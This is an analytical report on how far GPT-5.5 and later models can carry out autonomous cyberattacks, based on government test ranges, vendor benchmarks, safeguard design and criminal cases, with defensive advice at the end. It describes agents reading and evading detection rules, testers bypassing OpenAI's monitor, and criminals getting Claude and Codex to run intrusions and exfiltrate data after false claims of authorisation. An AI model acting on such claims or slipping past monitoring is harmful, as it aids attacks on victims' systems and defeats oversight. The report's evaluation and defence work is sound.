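The second set, CyScenarioBench, is closer to AISI's ranges. Irregular writes in *CyScenarioBench* that it studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced, and builds new private environments around them. In some environments, the model can try to deceive simulated employees or must extract passwords from recorded meetings. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation's defences and human behaviour.

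GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 challenges at least once and succeeded in 26% of attempts on average. GPT-5.4 solved 5 and averaged 9%. If Irregular made the same number of attempts at each challenge, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 41% of the time on the challenges it could solve, and GPT-5.4 about 20%. But on the AISI Expert tasks that each could solve, the two models were about equally reliable. GPT-5.5's reliability therefore improved more clearly on long attacks than on short tasks.

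GPT-5.5 also cost less per success than GPT-5.4, by a factor of 2.7 on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies' models are comparable, and lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is about three percentage points on 11 challenges, which is too small to show that either model is better.

### The US government's two findings

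CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reached a more modest conclusion in one part of its work. Before release, its experts tested how well GPT-5.5 could find flaws, exploit them and choose targets. They saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's summary.

AISI, however, found a substantial difference between these two models: GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones and GPT-5.3-Codex did not. Different methods may explain much of the disagreement. An expert who guides a model can supply the planning and judgement that a weaker model lacks, which can hide an improvement in what the model can do alone. OpenAI's summary includes no numbers for the probing, so outsiders can't tell how small the "marginal" difference was.

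GPT-5.5 had a clearer lead in CAISI's automated tests. Before release, it beat earlier GPT models on CTF challenges and on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. CAISI (2026) published further scores on 1 May in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult CTF challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

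The match with AISI's 71.4% on Expert tasks is a coincidence, since the two institutes used different tasks and token budgets. CAISI used more tasks, so its score is more precise, with a 95% interval of about ± 5 points, compared with ± 16 for the AISI score in the system card. That puts GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 well outside the margin of error.

### Why web tests gave such different scores

Two tests of GPT-5.5's ability to attack web applications gave very different results. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks on customers' systems), runs its agents against versions of open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. *GPT-5.5: Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. XBOW had early access to GPT-5.5 and published the results on the day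 of its release.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University, tested six models on web vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 did best, but it found and exploited only 16.1% of them in an average run. The agent started with just the address of an application and had 150 steps to find as many flaws as possible. The 15 applications contained 110 flaws in total, some of which the researchers had planted behind ordinary functions. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

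GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 33.0% even when it knew which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had, so finding the flaws was only part of the difficulty. XBOW's agents also had the company's own attack tools. Neither percentage measures how many websites GPT-5.5 could break into in general.

XBOW's comparison with Mythos Preview is consistent with AISI's April results in one respect. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 missed 18%, as in XBOW's earlier post, Mythos Preview would have missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did better for the same number of output tokens, but not for the same amount of money. Ziegler concludes that running GPT-5.5 for longer is often the better choice.

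### Turning known flaws into working attacks

Mythos Preview's lead was larger on tests of exploit development. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). For each one, the agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. Academic researchers designed the benchmark with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They turned off standard defences in the software and used versions of the commercial models with fewer safeguards.

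Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt than GPT-5.4 but less per success, at about $260 compared with about $420. Mythos Preview succeeded on 66 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 failed on, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29 that Mythos Preview failed on. If the two models were equally capable, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Some of the gap could come from the test conditions, though, because Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview and gave it an extra file of instructions.

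The gap also depends on the scoring, which counted an exploit only if it used the vulnerability the agent had been given. If exploits of other flaws are included, Mythos Preview had 226 successes and GPT-5.5 had 210. GPT-5.5 was almost as good at getting unauthorised code to run by any route, which is often all an attacker needs. It also did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

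Standard defences sharply reduced both models' results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, kept all of V8's normal defences on throughout. They gave each model 41 known flaws, the patch for each one, and three runs of up to 300 turns. Instead of only recording success or failure, they checked how far each model got:

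| Stage reached in at least one of three runs | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| Got past the sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| Took control of what the program runs next | 1 | 18 |
| Ran the attacker's code | 0 | 18 |

The sandbox confines the damage from a memory flaw. GPT-5.5 usually did not get past it, which fits OpenAI's finding that the model could identify promising flaws but struggled to turn them into full exploits. It did run attack code on one of the 41 flaws when using OpenAI's own command-line agent.

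Mythos Preview cost about four times as much per run, but that doesn't explain the gap. Models failed after using very different amounts of their turn budgets, so running out of turns probably didn't cause most of GPT-5.5's failures. However, Lee and Brumley used the publicly available GPT-5.5, and its safeguards may have held it back in some runs.

AISI's April tests could easily have missed such a difference. They used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, while ExploitBench used the stronger one, according to Epoch AI. The Last Ones also depends more on exploiting common weaknesses, such as reused passwords, than on defeating a browser's defences, and a model can be good at one but not the other.

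### Attacks on other networks

Liu and colleagues also tested the six models, which did not include Mythos Preview, on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. An agent started from one entry point and tried to take over as many machines on the attack path as possible within 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5 did best, completing an average of 31.7% of these tasks per run, about twice as many as Opus 4.7.

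The leading agents took over nearly all of some networks but barely got past the entry point of others. GPT-5.5's success rate on The Last Ones is therefore probably a poor predictor of its success rate on another company's network.

Most machines in each network had no exploitable weakness, and agents wasted many steps on them. They also missed connections between machines. In one case, agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have let them continue.

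The scores on long attacks look inconsistent until one checks what each of them counts:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ranges | Scenarios completed at least once in 16 trials | 93% |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved at least once | 64% |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Successful attempts | 26% |
| AISI's The Last Ones, 30 April | Successful attempts | 20% |
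| AISI's The Last Ones, 30 April | Average share of steps completed | About 69% |
| Liu and colleagues' networks | Average share of tasks completed | 32% |

AISI and Irregular agree closely on how often GPT-5.5 completes a whole attack. OpenAI's 93% doesn't contradict them, because it measures whether GPT-5.5 can ever complete a scenario. AISI's 69% and Liu and colleagues' 32% both give credit for partial progress, so the gap between them more likely comes from the shorter runs in Liu and colleagues' tests, the many machines with nothing to exploit, and the defences on some of the networks.

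### Refusals and the combined evidence

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) later tested GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on a hard version of Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks, at a cost of $1.16 per solved task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, but it refused 90.6% of the attempts and solved practically every task it did not refuse. GPT-5.5's higher score is therefore not evidence that it was the more skilled attacker.

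Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index in June. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of one to five months. The newer Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an interval of three to 13 months. The index includes AISI's scores, so it is not fully independent of them. It supports AISI's finding that the two models were above trend, and its May results, in which Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview had a large lead in finding flaws, because most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits.

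## Would GPT-5.5 succeed against a defended network?

Working alone, GPT-5.5 would probably fail against a company network with strong security controls. AISI couldn't test this on The Last Ones, a range with no defences. But on 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a much better protected range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer and stronger than GPT-5.5, failed every attempt there. GPT-5.5 may do better against weakly defended networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence, believes there are far too many of these.

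### What The Last Ones leaves out

In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI acknowledged that its ranges are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts with access to the network, and AISI planted a route to the goal.

Active defenders can undo an attacker's progress. On The Last Ones, a stolen password works for the whole attempt, but a security team that spots an intruder can change the password, disconnect the compromised machine and fix the weakness the intruder used. The agent then has to start again with fewer options, and it may not be able to get back in.

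Defensive tools can stop an attack even when nobody is watching. *Endpoint protection*, for example, is software on each computer that blocks or reports suspicious programs. If it blocks a technique, the agent has to find or build another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, turning on standard software defences cut the number of known flaws that GPT-5.5 could exploit from 120 to 21. But some tools miss a great deal. AISI once ran AI agents in a staging environment with the same detection systems as its live one, and a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

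Penalties for alarms would hurt GPT-5.5 in particular because it relies so much on trial and error. Suppose every action carries a small, fixed chance of setting off an alarm that gets the agent thrown off the network. If the agent reads 100,000 tokens before each action, it takes about 300 actions to use 30 million tokens, the least any model has needed to complete The Last Ones, and about 1,000 actions to use the full budget.

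| Chance that an action gets the agent thrown off | Chance of lasting 300 actions | Chance of lasting 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

These are only the chances of staying on the network, and GPT-5.5 would still fail many of the attempts in which it stayed on. In practice, most of the risk of being caught comes from a few noisy actions, such as scanning every machine, and a careful agent could avoid some of them. But an agent gains nothing by being careful on The Last Ones, so AISI's results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would avoid them.

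The attack could also fail before GPT-5.5 gets into the network. If the model could break into one network in four and then take over one in five of those, it would succeed against only 5% of its targets. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC found 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. An attacker could break in without AI and then use the model inside the network. Intrusions are common enough to make that realistic. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises in the year to August 2026.

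Finally, if nobody has planted a route to the goal, the network may not contain one that the agent is skilled enough to use, in which case extra attempts would not help.

### Can GPT-5.5 avoid detection?

OpenAI tested this on a small scale in one of its 15 range scenarios. According to the OpenAI system card, the agent must break into a machine, find the network's detection rules there, and use them to avoid the defences. If it trips too many defences at once, it is locked out for a while. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had failed.

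GPT-5.5 can sometimes get past automated defences, at least when it can read their rules. OpenAI required only one success in 16 trials for a pass, so we can infer little from the pass about how often the model succeeds. The lockout is also milder than a real security team's response, since the agent can wait and try again.

Irregular's tests suggest evasion is a persistent weakness. GPT-5.5 scored 54% on the firm's evasion challenges, far below its scores on Irregular's other tests of individual skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports evasion scores of 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research. Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on vulnerability research, so Irregular may have changed its challenges or test conditions between the reports. Still, the later models show no sign of improving at evasion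 as rapidly as they did at other skills.

### The scope of AISI's claim

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones "may indicate" that it could autonomously carry out a whole attack against at least small company networks with weak security, where the attacker already has access. AISI's examples of weak security were a lack of active defences, minimal monitoring and slow responses.

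This claim goes slightly further than the test, since The Last Ones has no monitoring, and even minimal monitoring might catch a noisy agent. AISI was also more tentative about GPT-5.5 than about Mythos Preview, which it had called "at least capable" of attacks on such networks. At the time, it had seen GPT-5.5 complete the test once and Mythos Preview complete it three times.

The Decoder stated more firmly that both models' capability is "clearly there" for poorly protected networks. That is true of networks that closely resemble The Last Ones, but less certain for poorly protected networks in general, because the leading agents in Liu and colleagues' tests took over nearly all of some simulated networks and barely got into others.

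### Do the results matter for real companies?

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says tests of this kind cover only the bare fundamentals. He says the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

Slater doesn't think the models are weak. He says Armadin's own agents, with extra training and human expertise, surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks a high score is poor evidence that a model could harm a real company, but he doesn't think the tests show that companies are safe either. Armadin sells continuous attack testing with AI, so Slater has a commercial interest in pointing out the shortcomings of benchmarks. But AISI agrees with him on the main point. In May, it called its ranges "small, undefended enterprise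 networks" and said its evidence did not show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

One reply is that many real networks are poorly defended too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech that far too many organisations "rest on weak technology and operational foundations", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. ITPro reports that he blames years of technical debt (old systems and shortcuts organisations have put off fixing) and a failure to put even basic protections in place. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell says in the same article that default passwords, weak credentials and exposed systems are still a problem. AISI built similar weaknesses into The Last Ones.

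The NCSC and security firms often see organisations after something has gone wrong, so their impressions may be too gloomy. Those impressions also don't show what share of companies GPT-5.5 could take over. But they are good evidence that at least some real companies resemble The Last Ones.

A second reply is that AISI's scores understate what the model could do. AISI used a simple agent and stopped it while it was still improving. Better tooling can make a big difference, as the UK government found when it used frontier models to look for flaws in its own code. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that models did best when given narrow tasks within a structured process, and that this design mattered more than the choice of model. However, human experts stayed involved, and finding flaws in code is only one part of an attack.

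A larger token budget is less certain to help against a defended network. GPT-5.5 improved with more tokens on ranges where a failed action only used up tokens. On a defended network, actions can set off alarms, so a longer attempt also gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Better tooling would help more if it let the agent reach the goal in fewer or quieter steps.

### Zero Energy: a test with stronger defences

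AISI recognised in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. That review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

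The company manages its Windows accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. It has three separate *forests*, for corporate, management and research systems. Each forest is a group of accounts and machines with its own administrators, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection runs automatically.

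The agent has to obtain the NT hash of the main administrator's password in the research forest. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often log in with the hash without learning the password. The agent gets no guidance beyond this objective.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

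The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 74% for 12 successes in 12 attempts and 72% for 11 in 11. Both Astra models are therefore reliable on this range, whereas GPT-5.5 was not reliable even on The Last Ones.

According to Help Net Security, the Astra models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges. An agent needs to work this way when nobody has planted an attack route for it to find.

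| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | None | Endpoint protection and other controls |
| Security team | None | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 (30 April) | No reported result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Failed every attempt |

### How realistic is Zero Energy?

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to start outside the company's internal systems and break in through its external machines. A configuration error in a router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services directly, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur reports that AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise". So even Zero Energy didn't properly test whether a model can break in. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models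 from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

The error also complicates the claim that the models got through a sound design, because a mistake that AISI's reviewers had missed helped them. But real networks also contain mistakes that reviewers miss, and attackers can use them.

Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI tested them with their safeguards disabled. It turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.

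In other respects, a real company might be an easier target. Zero Energy has no employees to trick, no forgotten servers and no years of accumulated clutter. It also has no cloud services, which Help Net Security notes is unusual today. Cloud services could make an attack easier or harder, depending on how well the company has set them up. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

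Haigh also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra support his caution, as the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reports, because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is reasonable for the models' performance on Zero Energy, but they might succeed less often on a real network, where defenders could interrupt them.

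Diario TI reports that Haigh expects attacks like these to be detectable, but says detection helps only if someone reacts in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. An attack of that length that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, soon after a security team working office hours had arrived. If the fastest run had started at the same time, it would have finished before midnight.

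### What the result implies for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 would very probably have failed Zero Energy as well. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with one to three for GPT-5.5. Sol was also ahead in OpenAI's system card for the newer models, where it scored 96.7% on 63 difficult CTF challenges, and even the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did better than GPT-5.5. If the router error helped Sol too, Sol failed despite that help, so success by GPT-5.5 looks even less likely.

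This is an inference from one model to another, and a run of failures can't show that a model's chance of success is zero. GPT-5.5 might also be better than Sol at some skill the range requires. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 92% on Irregular's vulnerability research challenges and Sol scored 85%, though the test conditions may have differed.

It is harder to say which defended networks would stop GPT-5.5. Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in several ways at once, so Sol's failures don't show whether the endpoint protection, the stronger controls or the lack of a planted route stopped it. Many companies' networks fall between the two ranges. A company might have endpoint protection on every laptop but also an unpatched server and a password that several administrators share. GPT-5.5 might well take over such a network on some attempts.

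AISI could help answer this question by adding one defence at a time to The Last Ones. If GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 20% to near zero once alarms had consequences, that would suggest monitoring is a strong protection against similarly capable models. If endpoint protection made little difference, companies would know not to rely on it alone.

Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that models newer than GPT-5.5 could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. For GPT-5.5, AISI's earlier and narrower judgement about small, weakly defended networks still applies.

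### The NCSC's advice

In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. For example, an organisation that decided in 2025 to keep an old server may have assumed that few attackers had the skill or time to exploit it. Haigh's other recommendations, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report them, would make each stage of an attack harder.

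To make it harder for attackers to get in, organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and put the rest behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private, encrypted connection). They should keep a record of which systems remain exposed and who is responsible for them, and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. They should replace old systems that can't be scanned, patched or monitored, or take them offline. Until then, they should assume that an attacker may already have compromised those systems.

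Haigh recommends limiting what an intruder can do by protecting administrator accounts and using passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. Organisations should require a second proof of identity where passkeys aren't possible. These measures would remove some of the reused credentials that an attack like The Last Ones depends on.

Organisations should also monitor continuously for signs of intrusion and be able to isolate affected systems while keeping critical services running. They should test their backups and rehearse their response. The ranges have no defenders, so they can't show how well these measures work, but an agent that can take over a network overnight leaves little time to plan during the attack.

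Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but says organisations now need to act on it more urgently. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI had already recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. It had also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protection against common attacks.

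## Who could use GPT-5.5's cyber capability?

Anyone could use GPT-5.5 after its release on 23 April 2026, but OpenAI withheld much of its attack capability from ordinary users. Security professionals could get more of it if OpenAI vetted them. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and commentators disagreed about whether this restriction still achieved much once a similar model was public. Criminal cases from 2026 suggest that a model's refusals alone are a weak barrier, though the reports don't mention GPT-5.5.

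### Public release or 40 organisations

On the day AISI published its results, the programmer Willison (2026) summarized them in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, writing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview but already available to the public. The security expert Schneier (2026) made the same point two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

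In early May, a criminal needed only an account to use GPT-5.5, but to use Mythos Preview they would have needed an accomplice inside one of the 40 organisations or a way into its systems.

Willison and Schneier were right about the model, but account holders didn't get the reduced-refusal checkpoint that AISI had. OpenAI also aimed to stop ordinary users from chaining exploits with GPT-5.5, which is much of what an attacker has to do on The Last Ones. Axios noted in its report on the results that neither model's powerful cyber capabilities were open to everyone.

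### How OpenAI restricts ordinary users

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests but also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, because programmers and security staff often ask innocent questions that sound suspicious.

An automated system monitors conversations as they happen. A fast program first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the threat the answer might pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to two activities useful to both attackers and defenders: searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale with AI agents, and developing chains of exploits. Only vetted users can get help with these activities.

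OpenAI may restrict or ban suspicious accounts, have staff review them, or ask their users to apply for vetted access. Many people reach GPT-5.5 through other companies' products, so OpenAI lets those companies attach an identifier to each user. OpenAI can then act against one user without cutting off the whole company.

Long attacks should be easier to stop than short ones, because the monitor has more chances to detect them. But an attacker who finds a reliable way past the safeguards can use it throughout the attack. AISI's testers found a way past them before launch, and AISI could not verify the final configuration after OpenAI's updates.

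Other outside testers also attacked the safeguards. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious bypass it had verified from their work. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses those testers found, but it provides little evidence about undiscovered weaknesses. OpenAI's claim also doesn't cover AISI's finding.

### Trusted Access and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Safeguards based only on the request can't easily separate attackers from defenders, because both may ask for the same thing. For example, a company might want a working exploit to test its patch. OpenAI's advisers on cyber risk recommended keeping much vulnerability research open to everyone, provided that users work on their own systems, open-source code or test environments. They considered some advanced defensive work too sensitive to open to everyone.

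OpenAI's answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes the safeguards for people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. On 7 May, it added a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. That made three levels of access:

| Version | Users | Work OpenAI intends it for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General public | General work, including programming |
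| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks to test systems |

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in the web software React. When a user asked for a working exploit, the public model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. The Trusted Access version wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live address and tested it on a local server, which it took over.

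Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that OpenAI still blocked even vetted users from using its models to steal credentials or write malware. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, a sensible rule because a stolen account could be very useful to a criminal. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* names Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners.

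Vetting establishes who a user is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular system. In OpenAI's example, the user simply types in a web address. OpenAI pairs GPT-5.5-Cyber with monitoring and limits on approved uses, and expects to widen access as these checks improve.

At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the public model mainly in which requests it would carry out. On 22 June, OpenAI released a full version that was also more skilled. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that this version succeeded on 39.5% of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues had recorded only 13% for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI must have tested under different conditions, but the gap between its own two figures is large. An attacker who got past the public model's safeguards would therefore have had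 a weaker tool than the vetted defenders.

OpenAI kept the full version restricted too (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). Other companies could benefit indirectly by buying products from security firms that use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. In August, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and again restricted access, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026).

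### Did holding back Mythos Preview buy time?

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start of at least six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, which left governments and infrastructure operators less time to prepare.

Schneier's post links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was "just as good" at finding vulnerabilities, though its users had to do more to organise the search. If that is right, skilled attackers could find many of the same flaws without either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The argument is weaker for unskilled attackers, who can't do the extra work, and finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack.

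OpenAI has a different objection to limiting these capabilities to a few organisations. It argues that this leaves most defenders without the best tools, including hospitals, small companies and local governments, which run vulnerable software too. The company sells access to its models, so the argument suits its business, but that doesn't make it wrong. According to Neowin, OpenAI had already offered the previous month's GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers.

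The case for holding Mythos Preview back is stronger than the 16 days suggest. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers what Anthropic's partners had. The partners' version was also stronger, especially at building exploits, and OpenAI didn't release a model that matched it on The Last Ones until roughly three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. So the restriction probably kept some attack capability from criminals for a few months, much less than Anthropic had hoped for.

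Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview.

### What criminals did with public models

Real intrusions provide some evidence of how much safeguards slow attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes three cases that the firm Gambit Security investigated. In one, a suspected ransomware operator used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in intrusions into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility, in late June. The model ran attack commands, ranked a victim's databases by business importance, and copied one out.

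The model refused once, when it recognised a live system whose owner had not clearly given permission. This delayed the operator only briefly, because the model carried on after the operator opened a new session and claimed to be authorised. An administrator might routinely ask for much of the other work, such as backing up a database or changing firewall settings, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time has little evidence for identifying misuse. Checks on identity and on an account's behaviour over time are more promising for this kind of misuse.

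The case also suggests that what attackers can do doesn't depend only on whether the very best model is released or restricted. Sonnet 4.6 was useful to a human attacker who already had access to the victims' systems, even though Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's more powerful line of models, never completed The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.6 also made mistakes, and a stronger model might have made fewer. At the Australian utility, it uploaded an edited configuration and the firewall became unreachable.

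In another of the three cases, the operator of a scheme called Zerofot used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, along with Claude Code, to build a scanner for passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. Between 5 April and 23 May, the scheme collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines. The operator told Codex that the work was for an authorised security exercise. Help Net Security doesn't say which model Codex was running, but the collection began 18 days before GPT-5.5's release, so the scheme can't have depended on GPT-5.5 at the start.

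Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on British schools in September in which some commands seemed to come from an AI agent. After each failed command, a new one arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, even when it was completely rewritten, which would probably take a person longer. But investigators at the security firm Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine and couldn't identify the model or tell whether it ran there or on a company's servers. GPT-5.5's absence from such reports is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't using it. OpenAI can see more, because it runs the model and can examine suspicious accounts.

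A company loses that advantage when anyone can download a model and run it privately. GPT-5.5's safeguards can delay attackers only until downloadable models catch up. In July, those models were about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests.

### A laboratory attack with GPT-5.5

The security firm Cato Networks tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network. Palmer (2026), in *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain*, reports that an agent given a single goal planned and carried out an attack from reconnaissance to data theft, gaining administrator control in about 40 minutes. Cato chose GPT-5.5 for the later scenarios because most attackers could get access to it.

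Cato may well have used GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards, so its result doesn't prove that the safeguards failed. The company belonged to OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defence and had also tested GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted users could get. The 40-minute run also drew on lessons from Cato's six earlier scenarios, and Cato's Guy Waizel credits the result to the combination of the model, good tools and information about the target. The test is further evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do for a capable team. Cato would have had to repeat it from a new, unvetted account to find out what a criminal could get.

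### What defenders did with it

OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May in response to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By late June, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 and the company's Codex Security tool had helped defenders find and confirm vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Firefox and Safari browsers and the OpenBSD and FreeBSD operating systems. In a five-day effort with several open-source projects, security researchers using OpenAI's models found hundreds of possible problems, and the projects accepted dozens of patches.

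OpenAI also reports that Codex Security's users had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, but the tool launched in March, before GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 can't account for all of them. MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities, but those involved GPT-5.4-Cyber. All these figures come from OpenAI, and they don't show how many of the fixed flaws an attacker would otherwise have used.

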